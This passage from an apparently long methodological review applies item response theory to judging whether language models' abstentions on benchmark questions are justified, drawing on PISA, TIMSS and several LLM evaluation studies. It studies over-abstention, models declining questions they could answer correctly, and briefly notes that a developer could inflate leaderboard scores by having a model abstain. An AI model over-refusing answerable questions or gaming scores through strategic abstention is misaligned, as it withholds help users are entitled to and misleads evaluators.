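Here X is 1 if the answer would have been right and 0 otherwise. When δ is 0, this is the two-trait model. When δ is strongly negative, say −10, people almost never skip a question they would have got right, which amounts to scoring omissions as wrong.

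In *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, Robitzsch (2021) fitted this model to mathematics answers from the 2018 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The data covered 167,092 students in 45 countries. On average, students left 8.4% of the questions blank, with a rate of 12.3% on questions that required a written answer and 2.3% on multiple-choice questions. Scoring omissions as wrong fitted the data better than the two-trait model in 35 countries. Estimating δ freely gave the best fit in 44 of the 45 countries.

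The median δ was −2.61 for written answers and −0.48 for multiple choice. For a student with a given tendency to omit, the odds of answering were therefore about 14 times higher on a written question she would get right than on one she would get wrong, but only 1.6 times higher on a multiple-choice question. Robitzsch never saw the missing answers, so these figures depend on the model's assumed form, including a single δ for each question format. Estimates of mean ability were nearly unbiased in simulations where that form was correct, but those simulations can't show that real students follow the model.

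The choice of treatment changed some countries' results substantially. Across the eleven treatments Robitzsch compared, a country's highest and lowest means differed by 5.0 points on average and by as much as 12.5, while the typical standard error was 2.2. Ireland, where students left relatively few blanks, ranked 15th when omissions were scored as wrong and as low as 23rd under other treatments. Sweden's mean rose from 491.8 to 501.3 when the blanks were dropped, though nearly half of them were not-reached items. *Nonignorable Consequences of (Partially) Ignoring Missing Item Responses* (Robitzsch, 2023) reanalyses a 2011 international reading test for four countries and reports a larger shift. With Austria fixed at 500, the Netherlands scored 540 when omissions were scored as wrong and 523 when they were ignored.

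Since 2015 PISA has treated not-reached items as if students had never received them, but it still scores omitted items as wrong. *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* reports that several psychometricians think an omission should never count as wrong, while others see this as a question of scoring policy that data can't settle. Robitzsch defends the current rule as fair because, if omissions didn't count, a country could raise its mean by telling students to skip whatever they didn't know. An AI developer could do the same on a leaderboard that dropped abstentions. That is a good reason to penalise abstentions in a ranking. But judging whether a language model was right to abstain requires knowing whether it would have got the declined questions wrong, and the fairness argument gives no evidence about that.

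### Omitting only after failing to know

Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, start from how a person might come to skip a question. Faced with several options, a test-taker either believes that one of them is correct, perhaps mistakenly, or has no idea. If she believes in an option, she picks it. If she has no idea, she either guesses or omits. Write K for the chance that she believes in the correct option, D for the chance that she has no idea, w for the chance that she then omits, and g for the chance that a guess succeeds. Then

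P(right) = K + D(1 − w)g

P(omit) = Dw

K and D depend on her ability, and w = 1 / (1 + exp(−ξ)) depends on her tendency to omit. If K is 0.5, D is 0.4, w is 0.5 and g is 0.25, she omits 20% of such questions, gets 55% right and the remaining 25% wrong. Lord proposed a similar sequence of steps in 1983.

To see whether a computer could recover the parameters, Kreitchmann and colleagues simulated 27 conditions, 100 times each. The conditions combined samples of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 people, tests of 20, 40 or 80 items, and omission rates of about 5%, 10% or 15%. Estimated ability tracked true ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 on the shortest tests and 0.97 on the longest. The tendency to omit was much harder to estimate, with average correlations of 0.48 on the shortest tests and 0.71 on the longest. Among the most able fifth of test-takers, the correlation for this tendency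 was only about 0.35, because people who nearly always have an answer in mind seldom have to choose between guessing and omitting. The tendency would be similarly hard to estimate for a language model that knows almost everything on a test, although benchmarks can be far longer than 80 items.

Kreitchmann and colleagues then used real multiple-choice answers from TIMSS Advanced 2015, an international test for students in their last year of secondary school. They analysed 5,966 students on 21 mathematics items and 4,078 students on 18 physics items. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and students omitted only 5.8% of the mathematics answers and 2.8% of the physics answers. From the fitted model, they estimated that a typical student who had no idea of the answer omitted it 7% of the time in mathematics and 4% in physics, and otherwise guessed.

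None of the 39 items fitted this model badly, compared with three for the two-trait model and eleven for the 3PL with omissions scored as wrong. Its ability estimates also helped predict the same students' scores on written questions. Using them alongside the 3PL estimates raised the share of variance explained from 58% to 60% in mathematics and from 36% to 38% in physics. The gain over the two-trait model was about four percentage points in each subject, but some of it may be unrelated to omissions, because the two-trait version in the comparison did not account for guessing.

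This model can't be used to look for over-abstention, because it rules out most of it in advance. It assumes that anyone who omits a question has no idea of the answer and, if forced to answer, would do no better than guessing. That assumption is reasonable for students who lose nothing by answering and have no motive to hide what they know, but it is doubtful for language models. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models got about 66% right on questions they had earlier declined, when guessing would have got 50%.

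### One hundred equally hard questions

An invented example shows how the treatments lead to different verdicts. A language model is given 100 open questions that are all equally hard for the reference models. It answers 60, 50 of them correctly, and declines 40. When asked those 40 again without the option to abstain, it gets 15 right. The answer threshold t is 0.6.

| Treatment of the 40 abstentions | Right answers | Estimated chance of success | Ability minus difficulty | Verdict on the abstentions |
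|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0 | Justified |
| Dropped | 50 of 60 | 83% | 1.61 | Over-abstention |
| Replaced by forced answers | 65 of 100 | 65% | 0.62 | Over-abstention |

All the questions have the same difficulty, so the IRT model assigns each of them the same chance of success, and the 40 abstentions stand or fall together. (The two-trait model would start from the 83% and adjust it according to how ability and abstention are related among the other language models.)

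But the model's actual success rate on the questions it declined is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, which is well below 0.6, so it was right to decline them. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a penalty of 1.5 points per error, so answering all 40 would have gained 15 points and lost 37.5.

Scoring the abstentions as wrong gives the correct verdict here, but only because it underestimates ability. The same 50% estimate implies that the model should also have declined the 60 questions it answered, and it got 83% of those right. The forced answers give the most accurate ability estimate but the wrong verdict, because their 65% averages questions the model did well on with questions it did badly on. The model had largely separated the two by choosing which questions to answer, and an analysis that treats all questions as equally difficult can't represent that separation.

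The model declined 15 of the 65 questions it can answer correctly. If it reliably knows those facts, each of those 15 abstentions was a mistake, even though declining all 40 of the questions it declined was better than answering them all.

Without forced answers, the analyst can still work out when the abstentions would be justified. Let k be the odds of answering when the answer would be right, divided by the odds of answering when it would be wrong. In the model Robitzsch fitted, k is exp(−δ). The odds of being right on the answered questions were 50 to 10, or 5, so on the declined questions they are 5/k. A threshold of 0.6 is equivalent to odds of 1.5, so the abstentions were justified if k is more than about 3.3.

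Dropping the abstentions assumes that k is 1, and scoring them as wrong assumes that it is infinite. In the example, k is (50/15) / (10/25), or 8.3. The PISA medians of 14 for written answers and 1.6 for multiple choice fall on either side of 3.3, and would put the success rate on the declined questions at 27% and 76%. Students' habits therefore can't settle the matter, and we have no particular reason to expect a language model to share them.

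### A two-stage model of refusals

There is one close precedent for applying IRT to language models that decline to answer, though it concerns political opinions. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 statements on social and economic issues and collected open-ended responses from six models: ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model, and left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each that they had trained themselves. Each model responded to each statement 105 times. Another language model then sorted the responses into four grades of agreement, plus "prefer not to answer".

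A 2PL model first estimates the chance that a language model declines to take a position, with a θ for its tendency to avoid answering and parameters for how strongly each statement prompts avoidance. (The printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator where the 2PL has a plus.) A second IRT model, for ordered categories, then uses only the responses that took a position to estimate a separate θ for how far left or right the language model leans. ChatGPT declined 92.6% of the time, the original Llama model 55.0%, and the four retrained versions between 0.4% and 12.6%. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid political positions, and that tests which force them to choose one overstate their bias.

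Some of this also applies to factual questions. A first stage that modelled "I don't know" could show, separately from accuracy, which questions often lead to abstentions and which language models abstain unusually often. Collecting open-ended replies and classifying them afterwards also avoids suggesting abstention in the prompt.

But the political statements have no right answers, so neither θ measures ability. The refusals probably reflect training to avoid controversy more than missing knowledge. The data are also limited, because the 630 responses to each statement come from only six models, four of them variants of the other two. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study.

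To adapt the method to facts, an analyst would replace the second stage with an ordinary 2PL for right and wrong answers. That stage uses only the questions a model chose to answer, so it would drop abstentions and put the chance of success in the 100-question example at 83%. The two stages don't connect a model's decision to decline with the answer it would have given, so the analyst would have to add that connection, either by assuming a value for δ or by forcing the model to answer.

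## Tests of prediction: can IRT foresee individual answers?

Judging an abstention depends on P, the chance that the language model would have answered correctly. To check estimates of P, a researcher can hide some of the answers in a response matrix, fit an IRT model to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden answers. Several studies have done this, but usually as a side check, because most people who apply IRT to benchmarks want shorter tests or better rankings, which depend little on whether any one prediction is right.

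### Shorter tests

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) follows the usual procedure of estimating 2PL item parameters once from the reference models and keeping them fixed for every new model. Since all the items lie on one difficulty scale, a new model can answer only a small part of the benchmark, and two models can answer different parts and still get comparable ability estimates.

ATLAS, the adaptive test that Li and colleagues built, starts each model at an ability estimate of 0 and gives it the item whose difficulty is closest to that estimate. After each answer, it updates the estimate and picks the next item at random from the five most informative ones left, so stronger models soon get harder items. Every model answers between 30 and 500 items. Li and colleagues estimated the item parameters from at least 3,467 models per benchmark and tested the method on several hundred others.

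The table gives the results when testing stopped at a standard error of 0.1. Each error in the table is the average distance from the value obtained with the full set of items.

| Benchmark | Items given | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 of 1,045 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
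| TruthfulQA | 48 of 627 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 of 5,600 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| GSM8K | 70 of 1,306 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
| ARC | 89 of 839 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

The short test uses far fewer items than the full one, and its ability estimates are at least as good as those from 100 random items. But the random items recovered plain accuracy slightly better on three of the five benchmarks. The full-length abilities also come from the same 3PL fit, so a small error shows only that the short test agrees with the long one, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a measure outside IRT.

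A standard error of 0.1 should produce an average error of about 0.08. On WinoGrande, HellaSwag and GSM8K, the average error was nearly twice that, partly because Li and colleagues used different estimators for the short and the full test. With the same estimator for both, the error falls to 0.087 on HellaSwag but is still 0.136 on WinoGrande. A margin around the boundary difficulty b* based on the nominal standard error may therefore be too narrow.

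Neither the 2PL nor the 3PL was better on every benchmark. On TruthfulQA, the 3PL estimated both ability and accuracy with less error. On the other four benchmarks, the 2PL estimated ability slightly better at this setting but needed more items (198 rather than 70 on WinoGrande). The item parameters worked fairly well for new models. When Li and colleagues fitted ARC without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family and then tested those models, the ability error rose only from 0.084 to 0.091. For models released after the reference models, it rose to 0.126.

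Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) report still shorter tests in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They fitted IRT models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97–99%.

When preparing ATLAS, Li and colleagues discarded items before fitting if more than 95% of models got them right or if their results hardly correlated with the total score. This makes sense for a short test. But a language model may decline exactly the kind of question on which success has little to do with general ability, so an analyst studying abstentions can't leave such questions out.

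### Judging the benchmarks themselves

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, turned IRT on the tests. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses two small neural networks. One takes the identity of a language model and produces its ability, and the other takes the identity of an item and produces four parameters: a, b, c and an upper limit that they call feasibility. Writing f for feasibility, the formula is

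P = c + (f − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

so that even a very able model succeeds only with probability f.

They fitted this to the answers of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3. Many items in ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU had high values of c, some so high that Zhou and colleagues suspected the answers had leaked into training data. Chinese SimpleQA, a set of 3,000 short factual questions, ranked first overall but ninth of the eleven for feasibility.

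Zhou and colleagues attribute low feasibility mostly to vague or badly made questions. But a well-made factual question can also get a low f if strong models each lack different obscure facts, because then no level of ability guarantees a correct answer. This matters for abstention because, at an answer threshold of 0.75, an item with f = 0.6 justifies every abstention, even by a model that knows the answer.

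Zhou and colleagues also used PSN-IRT to pick the 1,000 most informative items, then ranked the stronger models on them. This ranking's agreement with one based on human preferences, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.90, compared with 0.24 when they used every item. These values of τ are possible only if the comparison covered seven models, so the number of pairs in the same order rose from 13 to 20 out of 21.

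The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as an item with its own difficulty and slope, and gives each model the one capability score that best fits its results across the benchmarks.

### Why a total is easier than a single answer

Suppose an analyst knows that a language model has exactly a 0.6 chance of answering each of 400 questions correctly. The expected score is 60%, and the actual score will fall within about five percentage points of it 95% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about one point. But however many questions there are, the analyst's best prediction for each one is that the model will get it right, and that prediction will be wrong 40% of the time. Chance errors cancel in a total, and systematic errors can too, for example if the fit overestimates accuracy on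 chemistry and underestimates it on history. ATLAS can therefore recover accuracy to within five points without predicting single answers well, but deciding whether to abstain on a question depends on predicting that single answer.

Even estimates of total scores can go wrong when the scoring doesn't suit the formula. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, estimated models' full scores on four tasks from a few answers, each time leaving the model's whole family out of the reference models. With 64 answers, the Rasch model's average error was between 0.031 and 0.039 on law, medicine and mathematics, which was smaller in each case than the error from averaging the 64 scores.

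On WMT-14, a translation benchmark, the Rasch model's error was 0.128. The plain average of the 64 scores had an error of 0.020. The method that Helm and colleagues propose, which predicts a model's score by comparing the wording of its replies with that of other models' replies, had an error of 0.016. Guessing the reference models' average score, without using the new model's answers, would have given an error of 0.049. Going from 16 answers to 64 barely reduced the Rasch model's error, so an unlucky choice of questions can't explain it. The likely cause is that WMT-14 scores a translation between 0 and 1 by its overlap with a reference translation, while the Rasch model is designed for answers marked right or wrong. The same problem could arise with factual answers that earn partial credit.

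### How well IRT predicts hidden answers

Most studies that predict individual answers report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer had a higher predicted probability than every wrong one.

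Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, hid a random 20% of the answers that 172 language models gave on 22 datasets. Zhou and colleagues did the same with their 12 models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) hid 20% of the results on safety benchmarks in several languages and compared IRT with a simple average for each prompt.

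| Study | Method | AUC on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Rasch, one ability per model | 0.83 |
| Truong and colleagues | Rasch, one ability per model and dataset | 0.87 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Four-parameter IRT, classical estimation | 0.69–0.73 |
| Zhou and colleagues | PSN-IRT | 0.85 |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | Average result for each prompt in each language | 0.894 |
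| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | IRT without the study's extra term | 0.887 |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | IRT with that term | 0.939 |

We can use the earlier example, in which the gap between ability and difficulty was spread evenly from −3 to 3, to estimate how many verdicts would be wrong at these AUC values. With a discrimination of 1, the true probabilities would have an AUC of 0.86, and the best verdict would be wrong on 21% of items. The AUCs for factual and reasoning benchmarks are close to 0.86. PSN-IRT's accuracy on hidden answers was 80%, so it was wrong on 20%. The comparison is rough because real gaps are not spread evenly, but it suggests that the earlier estimate of one misjudged abstention in five was not too pessimistic.

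Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. The accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed right answers with false alarms) that Zhou and colleagues report imply that between 58% and 78% of the hidden answers were right, so always predicting success would have been correct equally often. The classical IRT fits, at 71–72%, may not have beaten that. They also had only about seven visible answers per item from which to estimate four parameters, and any estimate of difficulty is unreliable when there are few reference models.

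A harder baseline to beat is the item's average, the share of reference models that got the question right. Truong and colleagues compared the Rasch model with this baseline and concluded that much of the predictive power comes from the difficulty of the questions, not the abilities of the language models. They attribute this to having about a thousand times as many questions as models in their data. In the safety study, the average did slightly better than the simpler IRT model. If that holds generally, an analyst predicting whether a model would have got a question it declined to answer right could learn nearly as much from the share of other models that got it right as from IRT.

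A second test by Truong and colleagues looks more favourable, but it measures only how well the difficulty estimates rank questions. They estimated a model's ability from 50 questions, predicted its answers to 50 others, and repeated this for ten models. The Rasch model reached an average AUC of 0.78, against 0.50 for a baseline that used the tested model's average score. The baseline could only get 0.50, because it gives every question the same probability and so can't rank them. The estimated ability contributed nothing to the 0.78, because for one model the Rasch formula ranks questions purely by difficulty, whatever the value of θ. If every reference model had answered every question, sorting the questions by the share of reference models that answered each one correctly would have given the same AUC.

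Ability does matter when deciding which questions a model should answer. If a model's θ is one unit too high, a question on which its chance is 0.60 gets a P of 0.80. At an answer threshold of 0.75, a justified abstention then looks like a mistake. The AUC within that model doesn't change, because the order of the questions is the same. The AUC can therefore be high even when the probabilities aren't accurate enough to compare with a threshold.

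Log loss is more informative here, because it penalises a probability for being too high or too low. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the fitted probability of the observed result, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.69. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports a log loss on the English version of MGSM of 0.420 for the Rasch model, 0.383 for the 2PL and 0.381 for the 3PL. Most other languages and subjects show the same pattern. However, these scores are for the answers used in fitting, where extra parameters have an advantage. Truong and colleagues found that neither the 2PL nor the 3PL predicted hidden answers better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few language models to estimate the extra parameters.

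All three formulas give the language model with the higher θ a higher predicted chance of answering every item correctly, and more data doesn't change this. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains this limit for the 2PL. Suppose a weak model has learned the Finnish organist's birth year from Finnish text, and a much stronger model has never seen it. IRT will still give the stronger model the better chance on that question. If both decline to answer, the stronger model is more likely to be labelled as over-abstaining, although only the weaker one knew the answer.

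IRT has a clearer advantage over averages when the results needed to compute an average are missing. The safety study also hid all the results for one language at a time. The baselines that relied on averages for that language fell to an AUC of 0.50, while IRT reached 0.875 by using results for the same models and prompts in other languages.

### Questions that no reference model has answered

People mostly ask language models questions that appear in no benchmark. No reference model has answered them, so an analyst has no responses to estimate b from. The analyst could ask the reference models each new question, but that might take dozens of calls, and someone would have to mark the answers.

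*Beyond Scores* (2026) tested predictions for 41 models on mathematics questions that had not been used in the fitting. Standard IRT had no information about the new items, so it had to treat them all as alike, and its AUC was 0.50. The paper's own method scores each model on many narrow abilities and matches them to the abilities an item requires. Its AUC averaged above 0.81 on new questions from the same benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 on questions from a different one. All the benchmarks were mathematical, so the method was not tested on a new subject.

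Truong and colleagues predict a question's difficulty from its text. They feed the question and a short description of its dataset to Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, which turns them into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that tends to be similar for similar texts. The predicted difficulty is a weighted sum of those numbers. To find the weights, they replace b in the Rasch formula with this sum and search for the weights that make the reference models' answers most probable. They can then predict a new question's difficulty from its embedding alone. They call this amortized calibration, because the computation used to find the weights is spread over all later questions. They report that the predicted difficulties gave an AUC comparable to that of difficulties estimated separately for each question.

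In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of predicting the difficulty of unseen questions from their text. They estimated the true difficulties with a Rasch model, using answers from between 3,811 and 5,000 language models, so these targets should be fairly precise. They scored each method by R², the share of the variation in difficulty that it accounts for.

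| Benchmark | Linear prediction from embeddings | Best single method | Typical error of the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.19–0.20 | 0.37 | 1.44 |
| BBH-structured (logic puzzles) | 0.53–0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | about 0 | 0.09 | 1.60 |

The errors in the last column are in the units of the ability scale, and they are large. If a model's true chance on a GSM8K question is 0.60, an error of 1.44 in either direction puts P at 0.26 or 0.86. At most thresholds one would use, the abstention would be justified at 0.26 but not at 0.86. The same calculation for the logic puzzles gives 0.43 and 0.75.

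Cui and colleagues also asked a language model to propose reasons why some questions are harder. On GSM8K, these included having to carry intermediate results forward and having to derive a rate instead of applying one. These features seem to cause difficulty, because editing questions to make them harder in these ways lowered average accuracy by 15 points, and editing them to be easier raised it by 32. About 1% of the GSM8K test questions were hard because their reference answers were faulty, and these were on average 3.7 units harder than the rest. A model that declined to answer one of them would seem cautious, although it might well have known the true answer.

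A question's wording reflects how many steps of reasoning it takes, but may reveal less about how obscure its subject is. "In what year was this composer born?" has the same form whether the composer is famous or forgotten, and its difficulty depends on how often the answer appeared in the training data. An embedding may reflect how familiar a name is, but none of Cui and colleagues' three benchmarks tests factual recall, so we can't judge from their results how well this works.

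Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, drop the idea that a question has a single difficulty. In their contextual multidimensional model, each language model has a baseline α and a list of capabilities, and each question has a list of features of the same length. P depends on the sum

α + (capability 1 × feature 1) + (capability 2 × feature 2) + …

which takes the place of θ − b in the Rasch formula. With a baseline of 0.5, capabilities of 1.2 and −0.3 and features of −1 and 0.5, the sum is −0.85 and P is 0.30. Another model with different capabilities might have a good chance on that question and a poor one on the next, so there is no longer a fixed order of models. Shang and colleagues first estimate the features from the reference models' answers, then train a neural network to predict them from a question's embedding.

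They tested this on 11 of the datasets that Truong and colleagues had used, hiding a fifth of the questions at a time, and computed two kinds of AUC. The first measures how well the predictions rank language models on a given question. The second measures how well they rank questions for a given language model, which is closer to what an analyst of abstentions needs. Within a dataset, both were high. The new method consistently beat the text-based Rasch model at ranking language models and was competitive with it at ranking questions on most datasets.

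When Shang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the AUC for ranking questions fell much closer to 0.5. They report the 90th percentile of the AUC, which only the best-predicted tenth of language models exceed. Predictions for most models must have been worse, so they were probably of little use on an unfamiliar kind of question. Shang and colleagues advise against using such predictions in place of direct testing.

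### Predicting answers and measuring knowledge

An IRT model can predict hidden answers well without θ measuring knowledge, because anything correlated with success will predict it. Truong and colleagues, for example, replaced the estimated abilities of 67 language models with a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, which is not knowledge of any particular fact. The AUC on held-out data was 0.82, about the same as the 0.83 they got from abilities estimated from the models' own answers.

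They suggest that ability (θ) might measure how closely a language model matches the text of the internet, and difficulty how far a question lies from that text, but they leave this hypothesis for others to test. It is equally possible that θ partly reflects skill at following the required answer format, or the number of benchmark questions that leaked into training. Each of these would make some models score higher across many items, so an AUC can't distinguish between them.

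The choice of hidden answers also makes these tests less useful for judging abstentions. The researchers hid answers at random, or hid whole questions, languages or families of models, but a language model does not decline questions at random. If it has some self-knowledge, it would get fewer of the declined questions right than P predicts, as in the earlier example where the fit gave 65% and the forced answers 37.5%. An IRT model could therefore predict randomly hidden answers well and still be badly wrong about the ones a language model declined to give.

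## Analyses of benchmark results: is there one ability?

Whenever unidimensionality fails, the fitted probability for a declined question can be wrong simply because the language model is unusually good or bad at the question's subject.

The problem is clearest in the Rasch model, where only the number of right answers matters for θ. The formula shows why. Write x for a model's score on an item, 1 or 0, and r for its total number of right answers. Multiplying the probabilities of all its scores gives the probability of its whole row in the response matrix:

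exp(rθ − Σxb) / Π(1 + exp(θ − b))

Here Σ adds over the items and Π multiplies over them. Which items the model got right affects only Σxb, which doesn't contain θ. The row is most probable at the θ where the fitted probabilities add up to r, whichever items the model got right.

Suppose a test has 20 chemistry and 20 history questions, all with a difficulty of 0. Model A gets 18 chemistry questions and 6 history questions right, while model B gets 6 and 18. Each gets 24 of 40 right, so P is 0.6 on every item and θ is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for both. At an answer threshold of 0.5, the boundary difficulty b* is also 0.41. Every question is below that, so by this analysis both models should answer all 40. If A declined the history questions, the analyst would count 20 over-abstentions, even though A would have gained 6 points and lost 14 by answering them.

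At a threshold of 0.75, the boundary falls to −0.69 and the error is reversed, so the analyst would approve if A declined its chemistry questions, which it gets right 90% of the time. Fitting the two subjects separately would give A an ability of 2.20 in chemistry and −0.85 in history. Switching to the 2PL wouldn't help, because it weights some items more than others but still produces one ability per model.

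Once the total is known, θ drops out of the same formula, so the Rasch model implies that every set of 24 right answers among 40 equally hard items is equally likely. A split at least as lopsided as 18 to 6, in either direction, would then occur in about one in 4,000 tests. Model A's results would therefore be strong evidence that one ability isn't enough.

### How researchers count abilities

Real benchmarks cover many subjects, and the labels on the questions may not match the abilities that matter. Researchers therefore use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many results. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, gives the basic formula:

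x = Lf + e

The list x holds one model's scores on several tests, f holds its scores on a few hidden factors, and e is error. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor.

The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix give a first idea of how many factors there are. Each one measures how much the results vary in one direction, independently of the others, and they add up to the number of tests. For example, suppose two chemistry tests and two history tests have a correlation across models of 0.8 within a subject and 0.2 between subjects. The eigenvalues are then 2.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The first direction is the overall level, which accounts for 55% of the variance, and the second is chemistry minus history, which accounts for 35%. If all the correlations were 0.8, the eigenvalues would be 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and one factor would be enough.

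Random data also have unequal eigenvalues, especially when there are few test-takers. Horn's parallel analysis therefore simulates random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the corresponding random ones.

Another approach is to fit one factor, then two, then three, and compare the fits. Extra factors can always match the data at least as well, so the comparison has to penalise them. Two common criteria do this by adding a charge for each of the d parameters:

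AIC = 2d − 2 ln(ℓ)

BIC = d ln(m) − 2 ln(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the fit's maximum likelihood, m is the sample size, and a lower value is better. Researchers can also check which fit predicts held-out answers better.

These methods come from exams, where people usually far outnumber questions, but in benchmark data the questions usually outnumber the models. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, had 428 questions and 29 models, and couldn't run a standard confirmatory factor analysis because the matrix of correlations between questions was unusable. They used cruder statistics instead, and simulated the values each would take if there were only one ability.

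### Evidence for one dominant ability

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a single ability. All large language models start by learning to predict internet text, and the paper suggests that skill at this task outweighs everything else on most benchmarks. Its experiments, which include questions from five MMLU subjects, support this indirectly. The method measures how well success on one question predicts success on another, for each pair of questions, and treats questions whose results don't fit with the rest as suspect. On the MMLU questions, a faulty item looked more suspect than a sound one 86% of the time. If the five subjects had ranked the models in unrelated ways, many sound questions would have looked suspect too.

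But chemistry and history questions would also predict each other if they measured two separate but correlated abilities. Hardy and colleagues warn that their method flags too many items on a strongly multidimensional test.

Results from shortened benchmarks are even weaker evidence of a single ability. In *ZipBench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) cut more than 100 benchmarks to a fraction of their length, and the short versions ranked new models almost exactly as the full ones did, with an average rank correlation of about 0.98. But the researchers chose the questions to represent the different kinds in the full benchmark. A short test with the right mix of chemistry and history questions would reproduce the tie between models A and B, even though the two models know different things.

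Sharma and colleagues ran the most careful test, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject categories. They used the multiple-choice questions without images and removed 85 that every model got wrong. If the subjects needed different abilities, models' results on two questions should be more alike when the questions come from the same subject. But subject labels accounted for only 3.5% of the variance in the three main directions of the data, compared with an average of 3.1% in simulations with only one ability. After allowing for general ability, two questions from the same subject were barely more correlated than two from different subjects.

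Sharma and colleagues also simulated data with several abilities to check whether they would have detected them. When the abilities were correlated at 0.8, the test based on subject labels detected them in 79% of simulated datasets, but at 0.9 in only about a third. Clearly separate subject abilities are therefore unlikely in these data, but closely related ones remain possible.

The correlations between subjects, however, suggest more than one ability. Across pairs of subjects, the median correlation between the models' rankings was 0.43. With a single ability it should have been about 0.68, and only 0.6% of the simulations produced a value that low. A median of 0.43 is typical of abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6. The label test detected such abilities in nearly every simulation, so its result is hard to reconcile with this one. The questions may depend on several abilities that cut across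 the subject labels, which the simulations did not cover.

The questions were also very hard. Average accuracy was 17%, about what random guessing would score with six options, and the 2PL used in the study doesn't account for guessing. Many of the weaker models' correct answers may have been luck, so this exam is not ideal for finding differences in what they know.

Studies that analyse scores on whole benchmarks, instead of answers to single questions, often find a large first factor. Kearns reviews three of them. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in results. Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied 77 models and found that the first direction accounted for about 80%. Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied only 29 models and found three factors, the largest of which explained 33% of the variance the tasks shared.

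### Evidence for several abilities

Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. He tested this on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles, using a large sample of models from a public leaderboard. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and the logarithm of model size accounted for almost half of the differences in models' scores on that factor. When he included size as a predictor of the factors, the variance was spread over three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%.

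The general factor seems to have broken up because he changed the scale of the scores, rather than because he accounted for size. His version also transformed each accuracy p into ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that moving from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much as moving from 50% to 55%. When he ran another fit with this change alone, without including size, the split was nearly the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The apparent number of important abilities therefore depends heavily on the scale of the scores. IRT works on the transformed scale, so the more even split is probably the more relevant one. It still doesn't disprove a general ability, because the three factors may be correlated, and an exploratory analysis can often divide the same variance differently without changing the fit.

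For judging abstentions, it matters little whether size causes the general factor. If larger models know more of every subject, one ability describes them well whatever the cause. How much that ability leaves unexplained matters more. Size also doesn't explain all of the agreement between tasks, since the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

The evidence against a single ability is clearer on safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability on each benchmark for 134 of their models, then ran a factor analysis on the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The first two were almost uncorrelated, so how readily a model refuses harmful requests barely predicts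 how truthful it is. However, these factors mostly describe habits and values, which can vary across models along several dimensions even if knowledge varies along only one.

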